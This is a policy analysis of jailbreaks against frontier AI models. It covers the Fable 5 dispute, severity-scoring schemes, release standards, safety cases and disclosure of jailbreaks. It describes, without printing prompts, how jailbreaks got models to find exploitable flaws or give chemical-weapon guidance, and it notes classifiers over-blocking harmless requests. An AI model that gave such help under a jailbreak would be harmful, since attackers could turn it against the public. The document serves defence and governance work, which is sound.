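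As a trade-off, the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic hasn't published how much more often. Even a small increase could affect many people, since one extra mistake per 500 requests would mean 2,000 more blocked requests in every million. The Resilient Cyber writer triggered the existing filters while using Fable 5 to look for research on jailbreaks, and the product passed the request to Opus 4.8.

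This fallback makes it hard to say what the new classifier achieved, because Opus 4.8 is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same exploit demonstration. If Anthropic's comparison is right, an attacker who repeats Amazon's requests can still get much the same help from the same product, unless Opus 4.8 refuses. The change makes more sense as a precaution in case the technique works on harder problems, where Fable 5 has abilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. That precaution looks essential on the administration's account, but less necessary if Anthropic is right that the technique never gave access to any of those abilities.

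Anthropic also offered the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, faster warnings about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It started a programme on HackerOne, a website for reporting security flaws, for researchers to submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. FAR.AI tested the redeployed model later in July and found no universal jailbreak, but this result can't show how serious the original gap was because the test came after the change.

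### A scale for severity

The two sides had no agreed way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July Anthropic published a draft scale, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below.

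An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The highest score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's or greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
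- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models someone needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get the technique. A public one gets the full score, and one that takes months of specialist work gets 0.

If $C$, $B$, $W$ and $D$ are the four scores, the initial level is

$$L_0=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C=0,\\ f(C+B+W+D) & \text{if } C>0,\end{cases}$$

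where $f$ converts the total into a level. Assessors can raise the final level above $L_0$ but can't lower it. They might raise it if the jailbreak revealed a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to fix it.

It may seem strange to add these scores together, since a jailbreak's danger depends more on their product. A technique that is twice as powerful and works on twice as many targets might do four times the damage. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

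$$\log(cbwd)=\log c+\log b+\log w+\log d.$$

So adding the scores makes sense if each extra point stands for a several-fold increase in risk, and Anthropic describes the scale as logarithmic in spirit. This also explains the special rule for capability gain. If an attacker gains nothing, the product is zero, and a sum of ordinary scores can't represent that because the logarithm of zero isn't finite.

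Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model to find the flaw that month, when no other tool could, the attacker would have gained a great deal and the jailbreak would have been severe. If someone did the same today, the jailbreak would be CJS-0 even though the model's actions would be identical, because the flaw is famous and every scanner detects it, so the capability gain would be zero.

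### Scoring the Amazon report

The table applies the draft's criteria to the two accounts of the Amazon jailbreak. The administration hasn't published enough detail to score its account exactly, so its column is based on the assumption that the bypass did give access to abilities beyond those of other public models.

| Axis | Anthropic's account | Administration's account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because weaker models gave the same results | Above zero, possibly high |
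| Breadth | Not scored | High if the technique works on most codebases |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | High if an ordinary request is enough |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Disputed |
| Result | CJS-0 | Depends mainly on the size of the capability gain |

Anthropic defended itself partly by pointing out that the technique, asking a model to read some code and fix the flaws, was ordinary. That is reassuring only if the technique adds no capability. If it unlocks something dangerous, the same fact would count against Anthropic on the company's own scale, because almost anyone could discover and use the technique.

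Discoverability is harder to score. The draft gives a 0 to a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the full score to one so easy to find that it is effectively public. Amazon's finding could fit both descriptions. Accounts also differ on how many people found it. CNAS mentioned reports that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken Fable 5, while Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak. If several companies found the same bypass independently, an attacker could probably have found it too.

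The scale would therefore have narrowed the June dispute to the capability gain without settling it. Someone would still have had to decide whether to score what Amazon's researchers obtained or what more skilled attackers could obtain with the same technique. Under the draft, the question is how far a single successful jailbreak takes an attacker, which seems to favour scoring the results already obtained. That is quicker, but assessors could give a new technique a zero simply because nobody has tried it on anything difficult yet.

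### Weaknesses of the scale

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has a reason to score the capability gain as zero, because a zero ends the assessment. The rule against lowering a level doesn't prevent this, because it applies only after the first score. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies it evaluates will have the same credibility problem as one that software vendors run for their own products. Gleave's *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes a similar problem with reporting. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that developers dispute how severe a jailbreak is, set their own timetable for a fix and don't promise to act.

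Anthropic is at least drafting the scale with competitors, who have less reason to be lenient about its models. But each company will want leniency for its own models. An independent body could reduce this problem without scoring every axis, by choosing the comparison models and scoring capability gain, where bias would matter most.

Because capability gain depends on what else is available, a jailbreak's score falls whenever another developer releases a capable model with weak safeguards. The developer's own earlier releases can also lower it, since Anthropic's comparison for Fable 5 included five other Claude models. If every developer can use another developer's model as the baseline, each jailbreak can score zero while the total risk keeps rising.

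The draft should also specify whether a comparison model must give the answer without a jailbreak. Suppose two equally dangerous new models both normally refuse a request. If assessors count each as an available tool when they score a jailbreak of the other, both jailbreaks score zero, even though an attacker would need a jailbreak to get the answer from either. Anthropic's claim about the Amazon report avoids this problem for the vulnerabilities, because Anthropic said other models could find them without a bypass.

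Adding up the scores can rank a very narrow but severe jailbreak below a broad but mild one. If all four axes ran from 0 to 4, a jailbreak that gave experts a devastating attack on one important system might score 4, 0, 1 and 0, for a total of 5. A well-known trick that helps slightly with many kinds of attack could score 1, 4, 4 and 4, for a total of 13. Assessors could raise the level of the more dangerous jailbreak, but its level would then depend on their judgement rather than on the scores.

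Anthropic designed the scale only for cybersecurity, and some of it would transfer badly to biology. Capability gains are much harder to measure in biology because researchers can't safely test whether instructions for a weapon work, whereas in cybersecurity they can run several models on the same code and check which ones find the flaw. Judging a jailbreak by its breadth could also be misleading, because a complete recipe for one dangerous pathogen would be narrow but potentially catastrophic.

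Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak matters more for an agent that controls a company's servers than for a customer service chatbot. The article compares Anthropic's draft with CVSS, the standard system for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. CVSS gave security teams a common language, but many treated the score as a complete guide to what to fix first, even though it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether attackers can reach the affected system. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, has since replaced CVSS as the basis for its instructions to federal agencies on fixing flaws. Anthropic's four axes also leave out whether attackers are already using a jailbreak, although the company says it would respond immediately to one that was causing devastating damage to power grids or banks.

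The article favours moving the work to an independent organisation such as OWASP, a non-profit that is already developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author helped found that project, so this isn't a neutral recommendation. The project's founding members also include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, though they work alongside people from US government agencies and other organisations.

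### Rival proposals and a November revision

On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, CNAS had proposed a different scheme, also with four axes. Universality, unlocks and diffusion roughly correspond to Anthropic's breadth, capability gain and discoverability. The fourth axis, depth, describes whether a jailbreak works in a single exchange, a long conversation or an extended agentic task. Depth captures some context that Anthropic's scale omits, since a jailbreak that works throughout a long task can do more harm than one that yields a single answer. The universality axis also covers jailbreaks that work across several domains, not only cyberattacks.

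Under this scheme, CAISI and the National Security Agency would reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models from across the industry and assess its severity. The government would then choose a response based on that severity, from a patch to cutting off public access. Developers would no longer assess jailbreaks of their own models, but the agencies doing so would belong to the government that had just taken a side in the Fable 5 dispute. Unless the agencies published their reasons, outsiders would be no better able to check a severe rating than they were to check the directive in June.

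Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had proposed a newer CVSS-style rating based on capability gains, scope and how easy a jailbreak is to deploy. These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. An earlier Forum report listed its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The new proposal therefore has support from a wider group of developers than Anthropic's draft named, but it still comes from companies whose models it would rate.

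## How much resistance to require before release

Severity scales rate a jailbreak after someone has found it. Before release, a developer or regulator has to decide how hard a jailbreak should be to find. There are at least five standards for this, and a product can pass one while failing another.

### No known jailbreak, or no universal one

The strictest standard would block a release if anyone knew of a single jailbreak. Anthropic accused the US government of applying something close to this standard in the Fable 5 case, though the government never described it that way. To meet it, a developer would have to show that skilled people had attacked the product for a long time and found nothing. Hardly any release would qualify, since the UK AI Security Institute had jailbroken every system it had tested as of December 2025.

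The standard would also discourage developers from looking for jailbreaks. Gleave and Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, cite a warning from legal scholars that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the records could help someone sue them. A ban on releasing models with known jailbreaks would give developers another reason not to read reports of them.

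A more lenient standard tolerates narrow jailbreaks but forbids universal ones in the most dangerous domains, such as biological weapons. The reasoning is that a weapons project requires asking many questions. Anthropic describes its pre-release tests in these terms and has offered rewards for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies distinguishes a universal jailbreak, which can support a harmful process with many steps, from a trick that makes a model say something toxic once.

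The evidence that a product meets this standard is a search by skilled attackers who can adapt to the whole product and find no universal technique. The result depends heavily on who searches. FAR.AI's fixed attacks included no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but Gleave and Barton-Cooper note that other testers found one for cyberattacks.

The standard also depends on how "universal" is defined. Clymer and colleagues require answers as good as an unrestricted model would give, while FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the requests in a domain. A technique that worked on 53 of FAR.AI's 72 biology requests would not quite count as universal, though it could give an attacker most of what they wanted. The standard also permits any narrow jailbreak, no matter how dangerous it is.

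### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

Another option is to require resistance to every widely known technique. FAR.AI proposed such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, alongside its leaderboard in July 2026. It requires "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards", strong enough that no known or easily discovered version of the leaderboard's 67 jailbreak techniques, or of their combinations, reliably gets usable help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass casualty.

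Timm and colleagues argue that nobody can say exactly how secure a model should be without a detailed study of its attackers, but that a minimum is much easier to set. A developer should at least use defences that its competitors have described publicly and already run in their products. The researchers recommend five measures:

- Monitor the model's reasoning, which may reveal a harmful answer before the user receives it.
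- Monitor the model's internal activations for signs of a harmful answer.
- Filter requests and answers separately, with filters that can read common encodings and take the whole conversation into account.
- Train the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's.
- Test combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

Failing the standard is more informative than meeting it. Timm and colleagues write that meeting it "does not guarantee a secure model", because the standard leaves out some jailbreaks (such as those that adapt to the model's replies), some kinds of harm, and every failure other than misuse. But a model that fails has a weakness that a competitor's known methods could have prevented.

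The standard measures how carefully a developer has protected its product, which is worth knowing, but even a failure doesn't show that the model makes attackers more capable. The researchers made the graders' checklists of harmful details from the answers of a jailbroken DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Anyone can download that model, so an attacker could already get much of this information from it.

A public list of attacks also becomes less useful as developers train against it. FAR.AI plans to revise its list as new attacks and defences appear. Unless it does so often, a pass may show only that a developer has prepared for the test.

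### A minimum cost to the attacker

A regulator could instead require that finding a jailbreak take at least a certain amount of time or money. The UK institute has measured this in expert hours and FAR.AI has measured it in prices, although FAR.AI hasn't set a minimum price. This standard is appealing because a developer can produce evidence that jailbreaks are slow or expensive to find, but can't prove that none exist.

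The right minimum depends on the attacker. Clymer and colleagues' example concerns novices with less than $30,000, so a regulator might start with that figure. FAR.AI's lower limit on cost for Claude Fable 5 is less than half that, about $14,200. Because the limit rises in proportion to the number of failed combinations, FAR.AI would have needed about 2,100 failures instead of 1,000 to show a cost of at least $30,000.

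But the limit applies only to random search, and the price of a jailbreak collapses once someone publishes one, so a developer would have to keep checking the price after release. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer buys jailbreaks on the black market whenever they become cheap enough for a novice.

### No added risk beyond existing models

A developer may also argue that a jailbreak doesn't matter if the model adds nothing to what attackers can already get. Anthropic made this argument about Amazon's findings. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change publicly and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

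The evidence comes from comparing the new model with the best alternative on the same dangerous tasks. The standard has the same weakness as the capability-gain score on Anthropic's severity scale, which is that each developer can point to another's poorly protected model.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI limits this problem by restricting the comparison. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers can skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a "similarly safe or safer" model. Such a model must score no higher than a reference model on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk. It must also have no known difference in safeguards that would materially raise the risk.

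The reference model must have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025 or have completed a full risk assessment. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the model, including access to its parameters if another company made it. This rules out most comparisons with a competitor's closed model. A developer could still use an open-weight model as the reference, but only if the developer had no good reason to think that model's risks were unacceptable.

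### How to build a safety case

None of these standards estimates how much harm to expect. A safety case tries to do this by starting with a threat and working towards the risk that remains after all the safeguards. The example by Clymer and colleagues, published in May 2025, follows a hypothetical developer whose model could seriously help an attacker if it had no safeguards. The developer has to show that the protected model adds less risk than some threshold $T$. The argument has four main parts:

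1. **The threat.** Experts identify a route to large-scale harm and argue that the model can raise the risk above $T$ only by helping novices along that route. They then write a set of harmful requests that represent what such a person would ask.
2. **The attacker's effort.** Paid testers try to get those requests answered. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected model gives. The result is a curve for each tester that relates time spent to requests fulfilled.
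3. **The time to detect and repair.** Testers keep looking for jailbreaks after release. If the estimated risk is heading above $T$, the developer promises to fix the safeguards or restrict access within a month.
4. **The remaining risk.** The developer uses the testers' results to estimate the expected damage per year, then forecasts the risk a month ahead, on the assumption that every safeguard suddenly stops working.

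The testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues want them to have more skill than the average novice, equal or better resources, and large rewards for success. They shouldn't own shares in the company, since shareholders might prefer not to find anything. The developer also can't train specifically against the testers' attacks, except through the patching it uses on the live product, because that would make the safeguards look stronger than they are.

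The repair time affects how often a product goes unprotected. If a new universal jailbreak appears on average $u$ months after the last repair, and each one takes $r$ months to detect and repair, the share of time with an open jailbreak is

$$\frac{r}{r+u}.$$

If a new jailbreak appears six months after each repair and takes one month to fix, the product is vulnerable 14% of the time. Fixing it in three days reduces this to about 1.6%. An attacker who needs several months of help couldn't finish during one short vulnerable period, but could save the answers and continue during the next one.

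This part of the argument works only if the developer finds out about the jailbreak, and an attacker who keeps one secret won't trigger a repair unless monitoring detects it. The example also doesn't cover attacks by states and experts, and Clymer and colleagues leave attacks that take only days as an open problem. They also warn that very cautious estimates could burden companies with false alarms. Even so, a safety case shows critics exactly which assumption to attack, unlike a statement that testers found no universal jailbreak.

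Company frameworks have some of the same parts. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that each policy in its original August 2024 study set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons, and called for stronger safeguards on models that approached them. Anthropic applied such a rule in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter "ASL-3" protections.

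Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists later versions from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all dated between April and September 2025, alongside the EU code's requirements. A capability threshold sets the point at which a model needs protection. Developers still have to decide how much resistance is enough, and they can use a safety case to justify that decision.

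### What official texts ask for

The EU code comes closest to an official rule on jailbreaks. It is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models, and the experts who led the drafting assumed it would cover only about 5 to 15 companies.

Companies that sign the code promise safeguards that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", which the code says includes jailbreaking. The more a decision to release depends on a safeguard, the more thoroughly they must test it. They must also allow for the chance that someone gets past it, and can proceed only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable. With some exceptions, outside evaluators must also test the model. The code suggests that 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations.

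The code sets no success rate, number of hours or price. "Sufficiently robust" therefore means whatever a company can justify in its report to the EU's AI Office, which makes the code closer to requiring a safety case than to any of the fixed standards. This flexibility is sensible while measurements are so crude, but it makes the standard depend heavily on how critically the AI Office reads those reports. The drafting chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

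US policy has concentrated on what models can do. The White House's executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to create a classified test of models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.

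The order rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence, and it does not mention jailbreaks. Ten days later, the government restricted Fable 5 because of a jailbreak. Capability tests can identify which models need strong safeguards, but finding out whether a model has them requires attacking the finished product.

The White House said on 3 August that it had finished its voluntary framework for testing AI models. Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026) reported that it hadn't released the document, the measures it would use or a starting date. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether it includes jailbreak testing. In October, the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier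 AI Safety* (2026) argued that the public shouldn't have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions, without verifiable evidence.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would have government agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as they do for nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside AI companies to check compliance. Agencies would still need a way to measure whether a safeguard was strong enough for its level.

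The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a scientific assessment and doesn't set a threshold for release. It treats defence in depth as a core principle of risk management. It finds that developers have made progress, but that attackers still succeed "at a high rate" and worst-case robustness is improving slowly. These findings are a reason to require several safeguards and a plan for repairs, because a developer's defences probably won't hold indefinitely.

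### Whether to publish a jailbreak

All of these standards depend on people finding and reporting jailbreaks. If they publish their findings, outsiders can check a company's claims about its product, but attackers can also read the findings. Gleave and Barton-Cooper cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to use jailbreaking to troubleshoot weapons and plan attacks.

Under a long-standing compromise in software security, a researcher reports a flaw privately, the company gets a few months to repair it, and the researcher then publishes. Since 1988 the organisation CERT/CC has coordinated this process when a flaw affects several companies.

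The compromise works less well for jailbreaks, because a patch may block only one version of a jailbreak, whereas a software patch usually closes the flaw. Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their tests instead of copying them, because they expected developers to have blocked the exact prompts but not the underlying methods. Describing the method can therefore help attackers even after a patch.

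Bug bounties pay people to report flaws privately. OpenAI and Anthropic run them for jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Participants have to apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement, and the company grades their work against criteria they can't see. Under Anthropic's agreement, they can't reveal a jailbreak without the company's consent, even after the company has fixed it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper add that participants may not be free to warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

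Requiring secrecy about a weapons jailbreak is easy to defend while the jailbreak still works, but much harder once the developer has fixed the problem, because the nondisclosure agreement then mainly prevents the public from learning how serious it was. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 shows that a company can run a programme with fewer restrictions, although this one doesn't pay. Anyone can submit a finding without signing an agreement, report it to other developers, and publish it after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic.

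Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) offer less, excluding jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI provides an email address for reporting problems with its models. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper used it to report a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but received only an automated reply.

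Researchers also face legal risks. Looking for harmful answers usually breaks a developer's terms of use, and promises not to sue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Companies that sign the EU code promise not to retaliate against independent evaluators who follow certain rules, and generally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days after they learn of a finding. They can delay it longer if publication would materially increase the risk, which could be true of the most serious jailbreaks. The code's protection seems to cover only evaluators who have access under the code, not a member of the public who finds a jailbreak by chance.

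Two cases from 2026 show different ways of withholding a jailbreak technique. Amazon told the government about its Fable 5 jailbreak but didn't publish it, so the public had to rely mostly on Anthropic's description. FAR.AI published its test design, success rates and grading errors in July but left out details of the jailbreaks that worked. It gave the affected companies the full version before publication and offers it on request to governments, AI safety institutes, other developers and established security researchers.

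FAR.AI's approach is better for most serious jailbreaks. Readers can examine the method and qualified outsiders can check the results, while an attacker learns little beyond which models are weakest. That ranking is of some use to an attacker, but it also puts pressure on the developers of the weakest models. The drawback is that FAR.AI decides who counts as an established researcher.

Gleave and Barton-Cooper want an independent clearinghouse to take over such decisions. It would receive reports, grade their severity, alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, and let the finder publish after a limited delay. The US executive order also creates an AI clearinghouse, but for flaws that AI finds in ordinary software. In July 2026 researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC. The tool can pass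 a jailbreak to the right company but can't make the company respond.
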